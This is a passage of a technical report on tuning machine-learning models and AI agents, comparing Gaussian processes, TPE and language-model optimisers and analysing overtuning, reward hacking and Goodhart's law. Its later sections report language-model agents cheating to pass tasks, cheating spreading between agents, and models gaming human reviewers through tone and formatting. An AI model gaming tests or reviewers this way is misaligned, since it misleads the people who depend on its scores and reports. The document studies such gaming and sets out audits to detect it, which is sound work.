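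The Gaussian process only matched random search in the table. Its first ten trials were random, so it had little chance to help before the twelfth trial. On most of these datasets, the default was already about as accurate on new data as anything the searches found, so any optimiser had little to gain.

Greedy search also has trouble with noise. Suppose an agent's pass rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the search has tried ten configurations that are all equally good. The best recorded score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. A new configuration that is truly 5 points better will beat that score only about a third of the time, so the search will usually reject it. A Gaussian process handles this better because it pulls lucky scores back towards those of similar configurations. Re-running the best configuration before each comparison would also help.

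### Results with newer models

Language models have improved quickly at this task. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, Genentech, September 2026) compares three Claude models with a Gaussian process that used expected improvement. It disguises standard test functions by reordering, flipping and stretching the parameters and rescaling the scores. Each search had 120 trials. The table gives the average simple regret over five repeats for Claude Opus 5, the newest of the three models.

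| Disguised function | Gaussian process, one trial at a time | Opus 5, one at a time | Gaussian process, four at a time | Opus 5, four at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, 2 parameters | 0.0012 | 0.000001 | 0.026 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann, 3 parameters | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| Hartmann, 6 parameters | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Ackley, 5 parameters | 3.5 | 0.35 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
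| Rastrigin, 5 parameters | 20 | 8.4 | 20 | 12 |

Opus 5 did better than the Gaussian process on all five functions when it chose one trial at a time. Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, had done worse than the Gaussian process on four of the five, so the advantage of a surrogate that Brunzema and colleagues measured with Opus 4.8 may be smaller with current models. But when the methods chose four trials at once, the Gaussian process did better on three functions.

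Memory still explains part of this. The models sometimes named the disguised function in their reasoning, and on the undisguised Ackley function Opus 5 found the exact optimum. Hu and colleagues call its performance "brittle" because it depended on the disguise, the batch size and the number of parameters, while the Gaussian process was much steadier.

Comparing optimisers on real equipment avoids the problem of famous test functions. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (November 2026), an automated system mixed dyes to match three target colours. A language-model agent needed 52% fewer trials than Bayesian optimisation for one target and 32% fewer for another. It matched the third after 11 trials, while Bayesian optimisation had not matched it after 48. The agent's calls to the language model cost $20.83. The agent chose and programmed its own models of the data, so its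 success is not necessarily evidence for searching without a surrogate. Three colours are also a small sample, and general knowledge helps with mixing colours.

Other recent results are mixed. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) tuned networks that approximate solutions to physical equations, and a language model beat TPE in five of six comparisons, using 20 trials to TPE's 25. But in *STaSBO* (2026), a language model that proposed points directly placed near the bottom of the methods tested on science and engineering problems, with an average rank of 11.8.

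With very few trials, an optimiser seems to benefit greatly from information beyond the score. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each method five trials on 30 published machine-learning projects in *AgentHPOBench*. On a scale where 0 is the starting configuration and 1 is the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while random search and TPE finished slightly below 0. The agents could read the training logs and a description of the task, while the other methods received only the scores. The benchmark also counts the last trial instead of the best one, which penalises any method that is still exploring at the end, and five trials are too few for TPE to learn much.

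Editing code can also beat a careful search over fixed parameters. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) found programs that ran 5% faster on average than those from a well-designed TPE search. A TPE search over poorly chosen parameters did much worse and could not improve beyond the best program those parameters allowed.

Language models can also improve the Gaussian process itself. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote new kernels, and in all seven experiments the resulting surrogates predicted better than one with a fixed Matérn kernel. This approach may suit expensive trials, because the language model can use what people know about the problem while the surrogate still estimates the uncertainty of every prediction.

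### Matching the optimiser to the problem

The time and money each trial takes matter most, because they limit the number of trials. CMA-ES needs hundreds of trials to learn the shape of a problem with a dozen parameters. If each trial takes only a second, a language model may take more time or money to run than the trials it saves. If a bad trial could damage a machine, only the safe methods are suitable, regardless of the other considerations.

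The table gives a reasonable first choice for each situation. The evidence is strongest for using Gaussian processes to tune a few continuous parameters. It is weakest for the methods that use language models, because those results can change with the next model release.

| Cost of a trial | Parameters | Noise | Prior knowledge | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days, 5 to 15 trials | Common training settings of any type | Low | A familiar kind of problem with readable logs | A language model improving a good default |
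| Minutes to hours, 20 to 200 trials | Up to about 20, mostly continuous | Moderate | Sensible ranges | A Gaussian process |
| Minutes to hours, 20 to 200 trials | Up to about 20, mostly continuous | Moderate | A description that hints at good settings | A language model directing a Gaussian process |
| Minutes, 100 trials or more | More than 20, continuous | Moderate | A configuration that already works | A Gaussian process restricted to a trust region |
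| Minutes, hundreds of trials | Many categories, or settings that depend on others | Moderate | Little | TPE or SMAC |
| Seconds to minutes, many hundreds of trials | About 10 to 100, continuous and interacting | Low, or reduced by averaging | A rough starting point | CMA-ES |
| Minutes, dozens of trials or more | The program code itself | Low | Familiar code and a reliable test | A language model editing the code |
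| Any cost, with all trials run at once | Any type | Any level | None | Random or Sobol sampling |

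## When the objective is gamed

Researchers usually compare optimisers by the scores they reach. But a configuration can score highly without being good. It may have been lucky, the score may reward something other than what the tuners want, or the agent may cheat on its tasks. Running more tasks is the usual remedy for luck, but it does not fix the other two problems and can even make the optimiser more certain to choose a bad configuration.

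### Luck in the winning score

Suppose a search tests 50 configurations of an agent on 100 tasks each, and every configuration has a true success rate of 50%. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 61%, even though it is no better than the rest. With 500 configurations, the winner should score about 65%.

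Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the penalty for picking winners by an imperfect score the "overfitting tax". The tax depends on the total number of candidates scored, so spreading them over many generations does not necessarily let an evolutionary search avoid it.

Real configurations differ in quality. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 points, and the highest of 50 scores is about 63%. That score overstates the winner's true rate, which is about 53.5% on average, because only 9/34 of the variance in scores comes from true quality. A search without noise would have found a configuration at about 56.7%, so noise has removed about half of the possible gain, but the winner is still better on average than a random pick. When the noise is equal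 everywhere, a larger search still finds a better configuration on average.

### Overtuning

A particular search can still end on a worse configuration than one it found earlier. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer measured how often this happens. The incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the difference between the true error of the final incumbent and the lowest true error of any incumbent during the search.

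Suppose the first incumbent has an error of 20% on new data, a later one has 15%, and the final one has 16%. The overtuning is 1 point. Relative overtuning divides this by the best improvement, 5 points, which gives 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final incumbent is worse than the first. In the example of 50 equally good configurations, overtuning is zero even though the winning score is 11 points too high.

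Schneider and colleagues calculated this for stored results from seven large studies of machine-learning models. They left out the 38.5% of searches that hardly improved on the first configuration, because the ratio is unreliable when the improvement is close to zero. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their best improvement, but about 10% ended worse than they began. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

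All these searches used random trials or a fixed grid, so the figures do not show how a Gaussian process would do. Schneider and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Schröder and others, which compared random search with the random-forest optimiser SMAC on 64 datasets. SMAC's validation scores overstated performance more than random search's did, and the overstatement grew with the number of trials. SMAC's configurations were still slightly better on new data. This suggests that a stronger optimiser is still worth using, even though the configurations it finds owe their high validation scores partly to luck.

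### A score that rewards the wrong thing

Averaging over more tasks removes luck, but it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the measured objective a proxy and use "reward hacking" for what happens when optimising it goes wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A measured objective and an intended objective are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

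J_measured(π) < J_measured(π′) and J_intended(π) > J_intended(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ would improve the score and make the true result worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. The paper calls this pair of objectives, the score and the true value to the owner, hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher score than another and a lower true value.

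The second score becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it averages 1.5 clean rooms and a score of 0.5. Another policy always cleans only the attic, so it scores higher, at 1, but cleans fewer rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is allowed, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended objective does or gives them all the same value.

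A tuning search covers far fewer policies than that. Skalse and colleagues showed that every finite set of policies has some imperfect scores that are safe, but a team has no particular reason to think that its own score is one of them. The definition is also very strict, since one bad pair of policies makes a score hackable even if no search would ever move from one to the other. A hackable score can therefore be gamed in principle, but the definition doesn't measure how likely that is.

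### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Typically, the true result improves at first as the optimiser raises the score, then gets worse. Suppose an agent divides an hour between two jobs, with x hours on the first and y on the second. The score is 3x + 2y, but the intended objective is x + 2y. An agent that starts with both at zero and follows the steepest increase in score raises both until the hour is full, at x = 0.6 and y = 0.4. The score is then 2.6 and the intended objective is 1.4. From there, the agent can raise the score only by moving time from the second job to the first. At x = 1 the score reaches its maximum of 3, and the intended objective has fallen to 1.

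Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the effect with the same geometry in more dimensions. To measure how common it is, they generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it does not give the risk for a real system. They cite a 2023 study by Gao and others, in which a language model trained against a learned reward showed the same rise and fall. The fall was smaller when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

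Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping the optimisation early, before the true reward starts to fall. This works for methods that improve a policy gradually, but Bayesian optimisation can jump straight to a heavily gamed configuration on its tenth trial, so stopping after 20 trials instead of 50 gives no comparable protection.

A more useful idea for tuning is to compare each new policy with one that people already trust. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition by Laidlaw and others, under which reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy is truly worse than this reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards for the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues proved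 that

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²),

where D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies behave. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 standard deviations if D = 2. If D = 10, the bound is −0.41, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. The same improvement in score is therefore more trustworthy if behaviour has changed little.

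The bound does not cover policies that do things the reference policy never does, and those are often the worrying ones. A small change in parameters may also cause a large change in behaviour. For example, one new sentence in a prompt may change most of what an agent does.

### Agents that cheat

A language-model agent can also pass a test by violating the intent of the task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

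| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. A search over models, as in the comparison by Hua and colleagues, therefore also chooses among very different rates of cheating.

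The prompt also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it made four of the models cheat more. A search that chose among these prompts by pass rate alone would give the strictest one no credit for reducing cheating, and might well reject it for lowering the score.

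Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and on who is checking. Kouremetis notes that the US standards institute NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A team should therefore measure the rate on its own tasks rather than rely on a published figure.

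Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an example that an AI reviewer had rejected. If agents in different trials can read a shared record, one cheated trial could raise every later score. This would violate the standard surrogate's assumption that trials are independent, so it makes sense to clear shared records between trials.

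### Why a better search can do worse

Suppose the company with the software-repair agent is choosing between two configurations, and the test suite counts a cheated pass as a success.

| Configuration | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 61% |
| B | 52% | 12% | 64% |

The search picks B, which solves bugs at a rate 8 percentage points lower than A's. Running more tasks makes this mistake more likely. If each configuration runs on its own 100 tasks, B has the higher score about 67% of the time. This rises to 92% with 1,000 tasks each and is practically certain with 10,000. If A and B are the only candidates, choosing B gives a simple regret of zero.

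Sample efficiency is also measured by the score, so a more efficient search can reach a gamed configuration sooner. Suppose 5 of 100 configurations exploit the same flaw in the score as B and have the five highest scores. Ten random trials would miss all five 58% of the time. A search whose Gaussian process fitted the pattern after six or seven trials would nearly always end on one of them.

A poor search isn't a good defence against gaming, however, since it would probably miss the best honest configuration too. Gaming also decides the outcome only if it affects scores more than differences in honest performance do. If B cheated on 8% of tasks instead of 12%, it would score 60% and A would win. The study by Schröder and others seems to be the closest evidence on whether stronger optimisers are more prone to this problem, but it concerns luck rather than cheating.

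### Slopes and spikes

Whether a Gaussian process finds a gamed configuration depends largely on how gradually the gaming sets in. Suppose a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the instructions press the agent to finish each task. The agent solves 60 − 40(θ − 0.3)² per cent of tasks honestly and cheats on another 20θ² per cent. The score is the sum of the two:

56.4 + 24θ − 20θ².

| θ | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Score |
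|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 0% | 56.4% |
| 0.3 | 60.0% | 1.8% | 61.8% |
| 0.6 | 56.4% | 7.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 | 40.4% | 20.0% | 60.4% |

The score is a smooth curve with one peak, at θ = 0.6, so a Gaussian process should find it in a few trials. A team that started at θ = 0 would raise its score by 7.2 points, but the agent would solve no more tasks honestly than before. It would solve the most tasks honestly at θ = 0.3. The team couldn't detect the problem from the scores, because the model fits them well and 63.6% looks normal.

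Now suppose the agent cheats only when θ is between 0.90 and 0.92, and then passes 95% of tasks. Twenty random trials have a 33% chance of hitting this interval. A Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 0.2 may be less likely to hit it, because its trials soon concentrate on the best part of the smooth curve, and nothing reveals the spike until a trial lands on it. With more parameters, a spike can be almost impossible to find. If gaming requires each of five parameters to lie within a particular tenth of its range, only one configuration in 100,000 allows it.

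A spike is also easier to notice. If the surrogate predicts a score of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a result of 95% is seven standard deviations above the prediction. Someone should inspect the runs behind that result before the search continues. Otherwise, the search may fit the surrogate to a false score and choose similar settings for the next trials.

An optimiser that uses a language model does not depend on smoothness, so it could propose a gamed configuration directly. It may identify weaknesses in this kind of test from the agent's logs or from its training, much as some models recognised disguised test functions. If it can edit the training code, it has still more ways to game the objective.

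### Testing again on new tasks

The simplest way to guard against a lucky result is to run the best few configurations on tasks the search has not used. Testing five finalists on 400 new tasks each takes 2,000 runs, as many as 20 ordinary trials of 100 tasks. The standard error of each result is at most 2.5 points. Even then, if the five are equally good, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

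Akhbari describes an automated research system, AIRA₂, that divides its data into three parts. The agents train models on the first part, the second guides the search, and the third stays hidden from the agents and the search until the search is over. This protects well against luck and against agents that memorise particular answers. It would not help with A and B, because B would cheat on the new tasks too and win again by about 64% to 61%. Akhbari also warns that some shortcuts work just as well on held-out data.

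A tuner can also reduce the effect of luck during the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque that tuned classifiers on 118 datasets. Redrawing the validation data for each trial gave better results on new data, and choosing the final configuration by the surrogate's mean could improve them further. Setting aside extra data only to choose the final configuration made results worse, probably because it left less data for everything else.

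Redrawing the data conflicts with the advice to run every agent configuration on the same tasks. With a few dozen tasks and hundreds of trials, the search can favour configurations that suit only those tasks, so changing some of the tasks is worthwhile. Shared tasks are probably better when there are many tasks and few trials.

### Auditing for cheating

An audit checks whether a run passed without cheating. Checking only the passes is most efficient, since failed runs add nothing to the score. For B, 12 of every 64 passes (19%) involve cheating, so a check of 20 random passes has only a 1.6% chance of finding none. For A, 1 in 61 passes involves cheating, so 20 checks will usually find none.

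The team can model the gaming rate with its own Gaussian process and treat it as a constraint. Auditing 20 passes in each of 50 trials takes 1,000 checks, which is enough to steer the search away from configurations like B but not to certify the winner. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of runs involve cheating, the team would need to audit about 150 runs and find no cheating. A limit this strict can exclude A, the better configuration, because 150 of its runs have a 78% chance of including at least one cheated pass.

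Another option is to subtract the cheated passes from the score, which needs no limit. This can work even if the audit misses some of the cheating. If the audit detects a share s of it, the corrected scores are 61 − s for A and 64 − 12s for B, so A scores higher when s exceeds 27%.

However, this correction assumes that the audit misses the same share of cheating in every configuration. The search now optimises the corrected score, so it will favour configurations whose cheating the audit cannot detect. A configuration that solved 50% of tasks honestly and cheated undetected on 15% would beat both A and B. Kouremetis found something similar with prompts, where stricter ones changed the kind of cheating as well as reducing it. The auditors should therefore check the winner with a second method that played no part in the search.

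Reading the full record of a run is the most informative kind of audit, since a person may notice a form of cheating that nobody had thought to look for, but it is slow. At ten minutes each, the 1,518 runs that Kouremetis audited would take one person about 250 hours. Software can screen the records first and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check. NIST did this, and people confirmed every case it reported, but it acknowledges that its software may have missed some.

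Some tests check for gaming automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds opportunities to cheat to a benchmark of command-line tasks, and software can reliably detect when an agent takes them. Every trial returns a gaming rate along with its score, with almost no extra work. A high rate is a useful warning about a configuration, but a low rate does not rule out other kinds of cheating, because the rate covers only the planted opportunities.

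### Occasional expensive audits

If a full audit takes as many resources as ten ordinary trials, the team can run only a few. A multi-fidelity surrogate, like the one that combined small and large models in the searches for data mixtures, can use those few audits to correct the scores of configurations that nobody has audited. The ordinary score takes the place of the small model, and the audited score takes the place of the large one.

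In the example with θ, suppose the team audits θ = 0 and θ = 1 and finds cheating rates of 0% and 20%. A straight line between these points estimates the rate as 20θ%. Subtracting this estimate from the score moves the apparent best setting from 0.6 to 0.1, where the agent solves 58.4% of tasks honestly instead of 56.4%. A third audit, at θ = 0.5, finds a rate of 5%. Subtracting a parabola fitted through all three points gives the true best setting, θ = 0.3, where the agent solves 60% honestly. The three audits cost as much as 30 ordinary trials.

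Real audits also have sampling noise, and the method works only if the gaming rate changes smoothly. Audits at 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss a spike at 0.91. The search tends to choose configurations where the score is most inflated, so the surrogate may underestimate the gaming at the configuration it recommends. The team should always save one audit for that configuration.

### Asking people to compare

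People can also judge the agent's work directly. They often find it easier to say which of two repairs is better than to score each one, and a Gaussian process can learn from such comparisons. This brings the measured objective closer to the intended one, but each comparison provides little information.

Suppose reviewers compare A's and B's repairs for the same bug, recognise every cheated pass, and prefer an honest solution to anything else. If the two configurations succeed independently, A wins 28.8% of the comparisons, B wins 20.8%, and the rest are ties. A difference of that size becomes significant at the 95% level after about 300 comparisons. That number is reasonable for a final choice between two configurations, but far too many for every pair in a search.

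A search can also game human judgement when that is the objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained on human preferences learn to use an authoritative tone and neat formatting because people tended to approve of both. Reviewers who run the repaired program are harder to mislead than those who only read the agent's summary, but they take longer.

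### Searches that tolerate corrupted scores

Some Gaussian-process methods are designed for scores that an adversary has altered. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model the score in round t as

yₜ = J(θₜ) + random error + cₜ,

where cₜ is the corruption. The sizes of all the corruptions over T trials add up to at most C. One false score can do a lot of damage, because the surrogate also uses it to predict the scores of nearby configurations. In their example, a few scores that are too low make an ordinary confidence-bound search abandon the best region for good.

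If C is known, their remedy is to widen the confidence bounds in proportion to it, so that the search does not rule out a region too soon. The total regret, meaning the sum of the losses over all trials, then has an extra term of order

C√(γ_T T).

Here γ_T is the most information that T trials could provide about the objective. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett argue that no method can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C.

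Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, reduced the extra term to order

Cγ_T^(3/2),

which is smaller when γ_T is less than √T. Their method tests fewer configurations but runs each one several times and averages the scores. If one of four runs is 12 points too high, the average is only 3 points too high. The method works in rounds and drops a configuration only when its widened bounds show that another is better. On a simulated robot task, it kept performing well under attacks that badly affected an ordinary search. However, it needs to know C in advance, and the repeated runs are wasted if no score is corrupted.

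These methods suit faults that affect a few trials, such as a test server that briefly accepts every answer, but not an agent that cheats consistently. With scores from 0 to 1, if every trial of B is 12 points (0.12) too high, the errors over 50 trials add up to C = 6. If γ_T is 4, the two extra terms are about 85 and 48, ignoring constants. Total regret over 50 trials cannot exceed 50, so the guarantee is practically worthless. Averaging repeated trials doesn't help either, because they all have the same error.

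A method that uses only the scores cannot detect gaming. An agent that solves 64% of tasks legitimately gets the same score as one that solves 52% and cheats on another 12%. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the score, such as an audit or a human comparison. A team with a budget of 50 trials might therefore run 35 and use the rest of the budget to check the best few configurations.
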